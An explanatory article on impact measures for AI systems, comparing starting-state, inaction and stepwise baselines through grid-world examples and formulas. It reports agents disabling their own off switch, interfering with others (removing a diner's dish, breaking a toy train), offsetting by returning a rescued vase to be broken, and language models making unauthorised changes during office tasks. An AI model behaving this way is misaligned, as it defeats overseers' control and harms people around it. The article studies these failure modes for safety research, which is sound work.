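# Baseline choice and reference points in impact measures for AI systems

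## What an impact measure is and what its baseline does

An impact measure is a penalty that designers subtract from an AI system's reward. The more the system changes the world, the larger the penalty. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the system causes that its task did not require. The measure counts changes from a reference point called the baseline, which could be the world as the system found it, or the world as it would be now had the system done nothing. The choice of baseline determines which changes the measure penalises, and a bad choice can give the system an incentive to behave harmfully.

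### The side-effects problem

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard example, in which a robot has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward depends on speed and not on the vase, so the robot scores highest by walking straight through the vase, even though going around it would take only a little longer. In a companion example, an agent has to make an omelette. It also has an irreversible effect, but an unavoidable one, because an omelette requires broken eggs. A useful safeguard has to protect the vase while still allowing the agent to break the eggs.

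Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and the paper's lead author, defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. She counts even the loss of the Earth as a side effect in the thought experiment where a machine converts the planet into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. A general penalty on impact is appealing because writing down everything people value is hard, and a rule of thumb such as "change little" might be easier to write and still rule out the worst outcomes.

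Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split a reward into two components. The first concerns the task, and designers usually get it roughly right because the task is what they were thinking about when they built the system. The second concerns how the system should treat its surroundings whatever the task, and rewards leave much of it out because it has to cover everything that could go wrong. They connect this to the frame problem of early AI research, the difficulty of stating what stays the same when something else changes. They also set aside accidents that happen while a system is still learning. The side effects they study would occur even under the best possible policy for the reward as written, so better training does not remove them.

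Listing forbidden disruptions one by one may be enough in a narrow setting, but Krakovna and colleagues doubt that it scales, because the list takes a lot of human work and grows with the variety of the environment. An impact measure replaces the list with a single assumption that a large change is more likely to be bad than good, because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves. Lindner and colleagues, who take this assumption from earlier work, call such a measure a coarse approximation of the missing part of the reward.

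The problem also occurs in real AI systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers specified each task's goal and its permitted changes separately, then checked every change the model made against the permitted ones. Models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Many of these violations came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the researchers counted any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, but a score for task completion would still miss these failures.

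### The penalty formula

Work on impact measures borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. A *state* describes the world at one moment; in the small grid worlds common in this literature, it gives the position of every object. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The *reward* is the number it receives at each step. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one time step, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

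One could try to protect the vase with a hard rule. Suppose the rule says that the agent must always be able to return the world to its starting state. That saves the vase, but it also bans the omelette, however large the reward for making one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a penalty, which a sufficiently important task can outweigh:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state and b is the baseline state at the same time step. The function d, the *deviation measure*, turns the difference between the two states into a number. The *penalty weight* λ (β in Krakovna and colleagues) sets how much that number counts against the task reward. Lindner and colleagues use the same general form and note that it covers most proposals in the literature. The baseline, deviation measure and weight are separate design choices, so one can change the baseline without changing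 the other two.

Three baselines recur in the literature:

- The *starting state baseline* is the state of the world at the moment of deployment.
- The *initial inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing since deployment.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing in place of its latest action only.

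The penalty weight, λ, determines which side effects the agent will accept. A moderate penalty outweighs the second or two the agent gains by walking through the vase, but not the reward for the omelette, which it gets by breaking the eggs. If λ is too small, the agent ignores the penalty, and if λ is too large, it does nothing. The usual advice is to start high and lower λ until the agent begins to do something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the range of good values may be very narrow, in which case a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps can jump straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, a measure that nobody has outside a test environment. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested tuning λ in simulations close to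 the intended use, but conceded that this was not a very satisfying answer.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a recent experiment in which language-model agents could grant each other favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. When the researchers penalised favours that harmed the absent team, the rate of harm among "trap" favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the agents asking for help succeeded less often by the same margin. The penalty reduced both harm and cooperation, even though it targeted one harm that the researchers had already identified, which is easier than penalising impact in general.

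### Three ways to measure deviation

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Write R(x, y) for the *reachability* of state y from state x. If the agent can get from x to y in N steps at best, then R(x, y) = γᵏ with k = N; where chance plays a part, R is the expected value of that quantity under the best policy. This discount factor can differ from the one on task rewards. Setting it to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which in a world without chance is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot. With a factor of 0.99, a vase that takes 20 steps to mend leaves the intact state with a reachability of about 0.82, so a repairable accident costs something, but less than a permanent one. *Unreachability* is then

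d(s, b) = 1 − R(s, b)

The unreachability measure reaches its maximum of 1 once the agent does anything irreversible, because the agent can then no longer reach the baseline. After breaking one vase, the agent therefore incurs no greater penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show the same flaw in a grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box aside is irreversible in either direction, but one direction leaves it movable and the other jams it in a corner permanently. Agents with an unreachability penalty took the shorter route and jammed the box, whichever baseline the researchers used.

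*Relative reachability* is a deviation measure that averages how much harder states have become to reach than they are from the baseline. With n states in total,

d(s, b) = (1/n) · Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x. A box in the corner puts more states out of reach than a box against a wall, so it costs more, and agents with this penalty pushed the box the right way.

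*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of m auxiliary reward functions, which may be arbitrary, and for each function r computes Vᵣ(x), the most reward of that type an agent could collect starting from state x. The measure is the average change in those values:

d(s, b) = (1/m) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(s)|

Alexander Turner and colleagues used this idea to build attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, follows Krakovna and colleagues in treating the two formulas as members of one family of "value difference" measures. Each measure scores the actual state and the baseline state on every item in a list of things worth being able to do, then summarises the differences.

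Relative reachability in its standard form penalizes only losses, because the "max" in its formula turns every gain into a zero. Attainable utility takes absolute values, so it penalizes gains as well as losses. Either measure could use either rule, and neither rule is clearly better. Krakovna and colleagues tested both rules, with the initial inaction baseline, in a world where the agent could disable its own off switch. The versions that penalized only losses disabled it, because an agent has more options if it stays on than if it is stopped, and a loss-only rule does not penalize that gain. The versions that penalized any change left the switch alone. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system that finds a costless way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its main job. An impact penalty would discourage the system from using it.

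### A worked example

Suppose a small world has 10 states, 4 of which require an intact vase. While the vase is intact, the agent can reach all 10, since it can break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, the agent can reach only the other 6. This example uses undiscounted relative reachability, a penalty weight of 30, and a single time step.

The robot walks through the vase. Had it stood still, the vase would be whole, and the robot could reach all 10 states from that baseline state. It can reach only 6 from the actual state, so the relative reachability measure is 4/10, or 0.4. With λ = 30, the penalty is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If going around the vase loses 2 points of task reward, the robot does better by 10 points by taking the detour. At λ = 5 the penalty would equal the lost reward, and at any lower λ the robot would do better to break the vase.

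Now suppose the vase was already sliding off a shelf and would have broken by this moment anyway. The robot takes the same path and the vase still ends up broken. But the baseline state now reaches only the same 6 states, so every term in the sum is zero, and so is the penalty. Taking the detour would lose 2 points without reducing the penalty. The act, the deviation measure and λ are the same as before, so the penalty fell from 12 to 0 because the baseline changed.

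The sliding vase also shows how a baseline can go wrong. If the baseline is the world at deployment, the vase counts as intact forever, so the robot gets a 12-point penalty even if it stands still while the vase falls. It can avoid the penalty by catching the vase, which is harmless here but is an instance of *interference*, which means stopping changes the agent did not cause in order to keep the world close to the baseline. Now suppose the robot's task is to rescue the vase, and the baseline is a world where the vase broke. The rescue is then a gain of 4 states. A rule that penalizes only losses gives no penalty for it, but a rule that penalizes any change deducts 12 points at each step until the vase is broken again. The second rule creates an incentive for *offsetting*, which means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions in order to return to the baseline.

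### What the baseline is for

The baseline is used to separate what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway. On AXRP, Krakovna describes the baseline as "what happens by default", and any difference from it counts as the agent's doing. For example, when a person eats a sandwich, every future involving that sandwich disappears. A measure that penalized all lost options, with no baseline, would penalize the agent for this loss even though the person caused it.

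An inaction baseline requires predicting a default world that nobody observes, and the penalty is only as accurate as that prediction. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the environment to make the prediction. This is reasonable in a grid world of a few dozen squares, but it is a large assumption anywhere else.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the side-effects literature uses its baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to grade how well things went. Their own baseline is the value, as the designer judges it, of a future in which no one deploys the agent. Performance below that value is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The distinction between measuring impact and grading success matters in the case of the sliding vase, where the default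 outcome was bad and a penalty of zero means only that the robot did not cause it.

Three questions about the default divide the field: what it is, whether the agent can alter it, and who decides.

The default is easy to define in a toy world because the programmer supplies a no-op. Krakovna says doing nothing is less well defined in the real world, and Lindner and colleagues add that it is not always safe. They say the baseline should represent a policy that harms neither the environment nor the system itself, whereas a driver who does nothing will crash. Krakovna expects the impact measure that eventually works best to include some version of "how many options are left", but she is much less sure about the baseline. She thinks all the current proposals have drawbacks and there may be no elegant answer.

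Whether an agent can change its own reference point depends on how the designer computes it. If the baseline is the state of the world at deployment, nothing the agent does afterwards changes it. The stepwise inaction baseline is recomputed at each step from the state that the agent's previous actions have produced, so each action affects the baseline for the next one, and an agent could in principle exploit this.

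Somebody has to choose the default, and the choice can change the verdict on a system whose behaviour stays the same. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measured this effect, although its reference point is a list of permitted changes and not a predicted world. The researchers call the list an "explicit, auditable default" and do not claim that it is the universally correct boundary. Independent annotators agreed with the list on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority, and reached no majority on some others. When the researchers switched to a looser policy that counted only changes visible outside the organisation, the violation rate across the same 2,211 runs fell from 15.2% to 7.6%.

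## Comparing with the starting state or with a world where the agent never acted

The starting state and initial inaction baselines are both fixed at deployment, so the agent can't alter either one later. But penalizing differences from the starting state gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things, and penalizing differences from the initial inaction baseline gives it a reason to undo its own good work.

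### The case for the starting state

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute. It is s₀, the first state the agent saw, at every step, so the designer never has to predict what would have happened otherwise. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that it requires no computation, whereas an inaction baseline requires a full simulation of the environment.

The starting-state baseline also suits tasks that the agent can reverse. Some safe-learning methods also train a "reset" policy, which is rewarded for returning to states like those at the start. A robot that practises stacking blocks can then clear the table for its next attempt, and it learns to avoid anything it could not clear up. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalties of this type work well when only the agent changes the environment and the task requires no irreversible step.

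The main argument for using the starting state is that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, an assumption behind impact measures in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) relied on this assumption early, and *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turned it into an algorithm. In the second paper's example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. She would probably have broken it by now if she hadn't been avoiding it, so the robot can infer that she cares about it.

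Marklund and colleagues, drawing on Shah and colleagues, add a reason from evolution that applies even where nobody has arranged anything. People evolved on Earth, so they want the oxygen its air contains.

A plain penalty on change can even do better than the inference. In one of Shah and colleagues' test rooms, the vase stands far from any path that Alice would have taken, so her behaviour contains no information about vases. The robot that learned from her behaviour walked through the vase, while a robot that lost points for changing the room went around it.

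### Interference

All of this supports the claim that the starting state is good, but not that the world should stay in it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an agent with this penalty would resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show this, modelled on a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a hungry diner at the end of the belt eats the dish when it arrives. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. It can go around the dish or step into the dish's square, which moves the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

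A starting state baseline compares every later state with one in which the dish still exists. Once the diner has eaten it, the agent receives a penalty on every later step, just as if it had destroyed the dish itself. It can avoid the penalty by taking the food away. The routes are equally long, so the task reward favours neither, and any positive penalty weight is enough to make the agent take the food. Agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties did this. Agents with the cruder unreachability penalty left the diner alone, but only because they could not restore the starting state whatever they did, so they received the maximum penalty on every route and gained nothing by interfering.

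Shah and colleagues got a more destructive result with a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. One of their robots lost points whenever the features of the room, including the train's location, differed from their starting values. It immediately broke the train, which changed one feature (whether the train was intact) but stopped the train's location from changing again.

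A designer could leave the train's location out of the features, but would first have to notice that the train is supposed to move. Amodei and colleagues had warned that these penalties may be very sensitive to how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can be described as constant or as constantly changing. A designer who corrects the description case by case ends up writing the long list of exceptions that an impact measure is supposed to replace.

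The starting state is still useful as evidence of what people want. Shah and colleagues' algorithm gave no weight to the train's location, because no preference about it helped explain the state of the room, and its robot walked around both the train and the vase. Krakovna and colleagues expect the algorithm to interfere in changing environments because it relies on the starting state. It did not interfere in the train environment, which does change, but it needed a known model of the world and hand-written features.

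Few researchers still defend the starting state as a baseline. *Low impact agency* drops it after a paragraph because the amount of stagnation it encourages is undesirable in the real world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects it because it may penalise changes that the agent did not cause.

### A world where nobody switched the AI on

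An inaction baseline replaces the starting state with a prediction of the world if the agent never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed the most literal version, in which the baseline is the world where the AI never successfully switches on. In their setup, the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. The AI maximises its task score minus a weighted penalty R, which grows with the difference between the world given X and the world given ¬X. The gas is needed because a probability conditional on ¬X makes sense only if ¬X could happen. The designers can make ¬X as unlikely as they like, so they lose almost nothing by building in this chance of failure.

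With this baseline, the AI's mere presence counts as impact, because people would know that it was running. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that even the fact that it had done something might reach the news and influence AI development, economic policy or philosophy. If the AI can foresee such effects from every available action, no penalty weight will work, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

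Armstrong and Levinstein respond by putting the AI in a sealed box that hides from people whether it is on, so that the two worlds look the same from outside until the AI's own decisions make them differ. A message from the box would still reveal that the AI is on, so they suggest putting another writer in the box, such as a chatbot or a human, to write something if the AI fails to start. But an AI trying to avoid the penalty then does best by imitating the chatbot perfectly and doing nothing else. To get useful work out of it, the designers have to exempt something from the penalty, for example the content of its message, and Armstrong and Levinstein concede that the exempted message can still be very dangerous.

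They also describe a way to get a large, wanted effect by choosing the baseline carefully. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given both an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. The designers build two AIs and have each one measure its impact only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so supplying one coordinate is low-impact. Both AIs supply theirs and the laser hits. The trick fails if each AI can see that the other is running, because it would then know that the world it is reasoning about is not the real one.

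Another problem is that the AI may not stay off in the never-switched-on world. If the gas blocked the signal, the designers would probably suspect a fault and try again, so the baseline world would soon contain a running AI. Armstrong and Levinstein mention possible fixes but do not work them out.

### A world where the agent stands idle

Krakovna and colleagues use a version that is easier to compute. In their baseline the agent is switched on and present, but it takes the no-op at every step from the first. If T∅ is the rule that moves the world forward by one step when the agent does nothing, the baseline after t steps is the result of applying that rule t times to the starting state:

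bₜ = T∅ᵗ(s₀)

Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot, and people step around it in the corridor. With the never-switched-on baseline, if the robot isn't hidden in a box, anything people do differently because it is running counts towards its impact. With the no-op baseline, people step around a robot standing in the corridor in both worlds, so the effect cancels out and the robot has no incentive to hide.

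The no-op baseline can misrepresent what would have happened without the robot. If the hospital reassigned its porters when the robot arrived, nobody delivers anything in the no-op world. A robot that delivered half the medicines would look harmless or even helpful by comparison, although the porters used to deliver all of them. The never-switched-on world has much the same problem if the porters leave before the signal to switch the robot on is sent. To capture the whole effect of buying the robot, the baseline would have to be a world where the hospital decided not to deploy it.

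Doing nothing is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops suddenly while carrying a heavy box. A baseline in which the agent does nothing from deployment onward mostly avoids this problem, because the robot never picks up the box. The problem still arises when an agent takes over something already in motion, such as a moving car.

Either version removes the reason to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, the diner also eats the dish at the same step in the baseline world, so an agent that leaves the dish alone incurs no penalty for its loss and has none to avoid by removing it. The toy train also moves around its track in both worlds, so crushing it would create a difference between them. Shah and colleagues tested relative reachability with a no-op baseline in that room, and the robot left the train alone.

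Shah and colleagues think inaction is an attractive default because acting is more likely than not acting to ruin what people have arranged. The argument is weaker where the good state needs upkeep. In another of their rooms, the train stops after 10 steps unless someone gives it a fresh battery. The robot could tell from the missing battery and the running train that Alice had been doing this. When the task reward covered only the door, the robot with the inaction baseline let the train run down, because fitting a battery counted as a side effect and letting the train stop, as it would have without the robot, did not. Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and its robot delivered the battery.

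### Offsetting

Sometimes the agent's task is to prevent what would happen by default. Krakovna and colleagues replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points if it removes the vase in time. Each episode ends after 20 steps, and the right behaviour is to rescue the vase and then stand still.

Suppose the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase with 15 steps left, and loses 1 point for each remaining step on which the world differs from the baseline. In the baseline world nobody touches the vase, so it breaks. If the agent stands still after the rescue, the vase sits safely beside the belt, the two worlds differ on every remaining step, and the agent ends with 50 − 15 = 35 points. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks 3 steps later, the actual world then matches the baseline and the penalty stops.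 The agent keeps its reward for the rescue and ends with 50 − 3 = 47 points, 12 more than if it had left the vase safe.

No positive penalty weight produces the behaviour the designer wanted. If the penalty is c points per step, standing still earns 50 − 15c and putting the vase back earns 50 − 3c, so putting it back scores higher for every positive c. Once c exceeds about 16.7, even putting it back gives a negative total, and the agent does best by never rescuing the vase.

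The argument works only if the measure penalises the rescue. A measure that penalises any change always does, but one that penalises only losses may not. Undiscounted reachability gives no penalty, because the agent can still reach every broken-vase state by putting the vase back. Discounting gives a small penalty, because the baseline world is already in a broken-vase state, while the rescuer would need a few steps to get there. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 3 steps, the reachability of that state drops from 1 to about 0.97. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, this loss was enough to make agents put the vase back.

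The starting state baseline does well on the conveyor-belt vase because the vase was whole at the start and rescuing it keeps it whole, but this result depends partly on the choice of example. In a world where nothing changes unless the agent acts, the starting state and initial inaction baselines are the same. If the task in such a world is to move a box across the room for a one-off reward, and the measure penalises moving it, either baseline gives the agent a reason to carry the box back afterwards.

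Offsetting grows more dangerous with time. *Low impact agency* points out that people and other agents may have made decisions that rely on a change made long ago, so reversing it can cause severe harm. If a system opened a road 10 years ago and families have since built houses along it, the initial inaction baseline still has no road, so the penalty still favours closing the road. The same problem can arise if designers add the impact penalty to a system that has been running without one, because the penalty then favours reversing everything the system did before.

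Some offsetting is desirable, however. A robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries should close it again, and the initial inaction baseline rewards it for doing so. *Low impact agency* therefore suggests that a short-term incentive to offset may be useful. The baseline cannot distinguish closing the door from undoing the rescue of the vase, because both return the world to what it would have been if the agent had never acted. Saving the vase was the purpose of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means to fetching groceries. Krakovna and three of her earlier co-authors later argued, with Richard Ngo, that the task reward should supply this distinction.

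### Chance and chaos

In most environments, the world without the agent could unfold in more than one way, rather than following the single course assumed so far. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because breakfast is apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. Compared with the one world that would otherwise have followed, the AI changed the government. But any number of trivial events could have done the same, and they say that this should not count as high impact.

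They therefore compare probabilities. The designers choose a very large number of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for a complete set of values for these facts. One of their penalties is the largest change in the probability of any such set:

R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

Suppose a simplified version considers only one fact, the winner of the election, and Alice has a 50% chance whatever the voter eats, as far as anyone can predict. The penalty for affecting the voter's breakfast is then zero. If the AI instead rigged the count so that Alice had a 99% chance, the penalty would be 0.49. The designers have to leave out facts tied directly to the AI being on, such as its own electricity consumption, or the penalty would never be small.

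Wainwright and Eckersley's test environment, SafeLife, applies this idea on a grid whose cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent earns points for creating patterns in some places and removing them in others, and it can easily wreck neutral patterns nearby. Small disturbances can spread far. Some boards also contain "spawners", which create new living cells at random.

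If the starting position is even slightly uncertain, or a spawner is present, no single state can serve as the inaction baseline, so Wainwright and Eckersley use the whole range of outcomes. If the agent's episode lasts t steps, they run a copy of the board for t steps without the agent and then record the next 1,000 states. They also record 1,000 states after the agent has finished. For each set, they calculate how often each type of cell occupies each square, which gives two density maps for each type.

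The deviation measure is the *earth-mover distance*, the smallest weighted total of density shifts that turns one map into the other. The weight for moving one unit of density by D squares is tanh(D/5), which rises quickly and then levels off at 1. A pattern that ends up one square from where it would have been adds about 0.2 per cell to the distance, and one displaced by five squares adds about 0.76 per cell. A cell that appears or vanishes adds 1. A patch of cells that churns at random has much the same density map in both runs, so the agent receives little penalty for altering its details.

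The method treats 1,000 successive states of one run as a fair sample of everything that could have happened. This is reasonable on a small board, where patterns soon settle down, repeat or churn, but it would be a poor assumption about human history. Sampling error alone makes two runs without an agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of random cells. Wainwright and Eckersley intend the measure only for grading agents after training, and they describe finding the best baseline for training as "very much an unsolved problem".

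### Future tasks and a proof about interference

Until 2020, researchers recognised interference mainly by example. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defined it formally and presented a method that provably avoids it in deterministic environments.

The method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for keeping possible later tasks achievable. In each later task i, the agent must reach some goal state, and F(i) is the probability that it will be given that task. The goal's reachability from the present state s is γ raised to the power Nᵢ(s), where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach it. The extra reward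 is proportional to the average reachability across tasks, weighted by F.

On its own, this extra reward makes the agent interfere. Any task involving the sushi becomes impossible once the diner has eaten it, so the agent is better off taking the dish. The general definition of the problem leaves out the ordinary task reward, so the agent collects only the extra reward. Let π′ be the *baseline policy*, the default way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and let W(π) be the total discounted extra reward that a policy π collects from the start. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy π has W(π) > W(π′), because an agent with no task to do should have no reason to depart from the default.

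They illustrate the definition with a world of two states. By default the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can never return, but the agent can hold it in state 0. Holding it keeps both goals achievable, although goal 1 is then always one step away. Working through the sums, the agent gains by holding the world still whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless goal 1 is at least 100 times as likely as goal 0. So under almost any distribution of future tasks, an agent that values its options will try to prevent an irreversible change.

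The remedy is to run an imaginary second agent. This reference agent follows the baseline policy from the start of the episode, for as many steps as the real agent has taken, and arrives in a state s′. Both agents then pursue the later task, and the real agent gets credit only once both have reached the goal. In a world without chance, task i now contributes

γ raised to the power max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

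If the diner has eaten the sushi in the reference world, the reference agent can never complete a sushi task, so the real agent gets no reward for saving the dish.

The researchers prove that with this change W(π) ≤ W(π′) for every policy π, provided the environment is deterministic. The larger of the two step counts is never less than the reference agent's count, and γ is below 1, so no task can contribute more than γ raised to the power Nᵢ(s′), which is what it contributes when the real agent follows the baseline policy. This bound holds for every task at every step, so it also holds for the total. In deterministic environments the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline, so the proof also covers that penalty.

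The proof does not hold when the environment involves chance. In the researchers' example, an agent stands idle in a room with a vase, and in 10% of cases a person comes in and knocks the vase over. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. Suppose one future task needs the vase and is worth 1 point if agents in both the actual world and the reference world could do it. If chance runs separately in the two worlds, an idle agent finds the vase whole in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that blocks the person's way is certain to keep its own vase whole, which raises its expected score to 0.9. The extra 0.09 gives the agent an incentive to interfere, although the baseline policy is the same as before.

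The two worlds can differ in whether the person comes in. Holding the random seed fixed, which is the number a simulator uses to generate all its chance events, solves this problem because the person then comes in either in both worlds or in neither. The idle agent and the agent that blocks the person both score 0.9, so blocking brings no gain. An agent that breaks the vase scores zero. But only a simulator has a seed, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this in practice outside one, because it would require knowing what each chance event would have been had the agent behaved differently.

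Fixing the seed also conflicts with SafeLife's treatment of chaos. With the seed fixed, the baseline is again a single course of events, so the breakfast that swings an election counts as an enormous impact. Comparing whole distributions avoids this problem but can miss damage the agent causes. An agent could stop every person from breaking the vase and then break it itself in a random 10% of cases. The distribution of outcomes would be the same as if it had done nothing, even though it had prevented every accident and caused all the damage. Both comparisons are needed in a world with chaotic processes and clumsy people, but none of these researchers combines them.

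### No deployment as a standard of performance

The world without the agent can also serve as a standard for judging performance. Marklund and colleagues use their *baseline value*, the value to the designer of a future with no deployment, in this way. In the spirit of Armstrong and Levinstein, they use a separate rule for how the world develops when the agent is absent, so "absent" need not mean "present and doing nothing".

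To measure how much harm an agent does by falling below the baseline value, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the *orthogonal value*. This is the expected value of a sequence of states that is independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. In the building game Minecraft, one such simple distribution fills every cell of the map with a random block. The result would contain no houses or parks, but almost certainly nothing the designer especially hates either. It is therefore far better than what a malicious agent could bring about, and they think it more closely matches the usual worry about AI, which is that a system destroys what people value as a by-product of pursuing something else.

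Performance V is then *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

At η = 0, this means only that the outcome was no better than it would have been without the agent. At η = 1, it means that the agent wiped out everything that made the existing world better than an arbitrary one. The scale makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the value of the arbitrary world. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases, but they acknowledge contrived exceptions where human activity makes things worse.

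Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid in which a person gradually moves the state towards a favourite square. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the state already being good at deployment, and about 3.7 comes from the improvements the person would go on to make, which the starting state baseline leaves out. An agent that kept the world exactly as it found it would preserve the 4.1 but prevent the 3.7. On their scale, its performance would be η-catastrophic for every η up to about 0.47, even though a penalty based on the starting state would be zero.

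They do not propose using the baseline value as a penalty. Calculating it requires the designer's true preferences, or at least a probability distribution over them, and an impact measure is supposed to work without these. The two uses can also lead to opposite evaluations of the same act. Rescuing the vase from the conveyor belt raises performance above the baseline value, so it counts as a benefit, but penalizing any departure from initial inaction means the agent is penalized for the rescue until the vase is broken.

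## Comparing with a world where the agent skipped only its latest action

With the initial inaction baseline, an agent incurs a penalty for every past change, at every step, for as long as the change lasts. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a reference point that moves with the agent. Their stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with a no-op. If sₜ₋₁ is the real state just before that action, and T∅ again moves the world forward by one step while the agent does nothing, then

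bₜ = T∅(sₜ₋₁)

Everything the agent did earlier is already part of sₜ₋₁. It therefore appears in both the baseline and the actual world, and cancels out.

### The case for the stepwise baseline

The main advantage is that the agent gains nothing by undoing its own work. Suppose that in the conveyor belt example, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase, with a 10-point penalty for taking it off the belt and another 10 for putting it back. An agent that rescues the vase and then stands still ends with 40 points, because standing still matches the baseline and adds no further penalty. An agent that puts the vase back ends with 30. Standing still scores higher at any positive penalty weight, whereas with the initial inaction baseline it always scored lower. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty for each change coming only once, at the same time as any reward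 for it.

The stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to stop changes that would happen anyway. In the sushi restaurant, the diner eats the dish whether the agent moves or waits, so the loss of the dish adds nothing to the penalty.

The stepwise baseline also includes people's responses to the agent's earlier actions. In the example of the road opened 10 years ago, it contains both the road and the houses, so closing the road now would count as a large impact. Turner and colleagues see each baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. The starting state baseline assumes that the world was in good order at deployment, and the initial inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way were. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep readjusting to what the agent does.

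The stepwise baseline also requires less prediction. After 10,000 steps, the initial inaction baseline requires simulating 10,000 steps that never happened, while the stepwise baseline requires simulating one step from a state the agent has just observed. *Low impact agency* describes this as replacing a question about an alternative past with a question about the consequences of acting now. For reasons like these, the stepwise baseline became the usual choice. Recent work such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still uses it, noting that an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty.

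### The AUP objective

Turner and colleagues built the stepwise baseline into attainable utility preservation (AUP), their penalty based on auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and pursued goal i as well as possible from then on. With ∅ for the no-op and R for the task reward, the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · ( Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ) / ( Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) )

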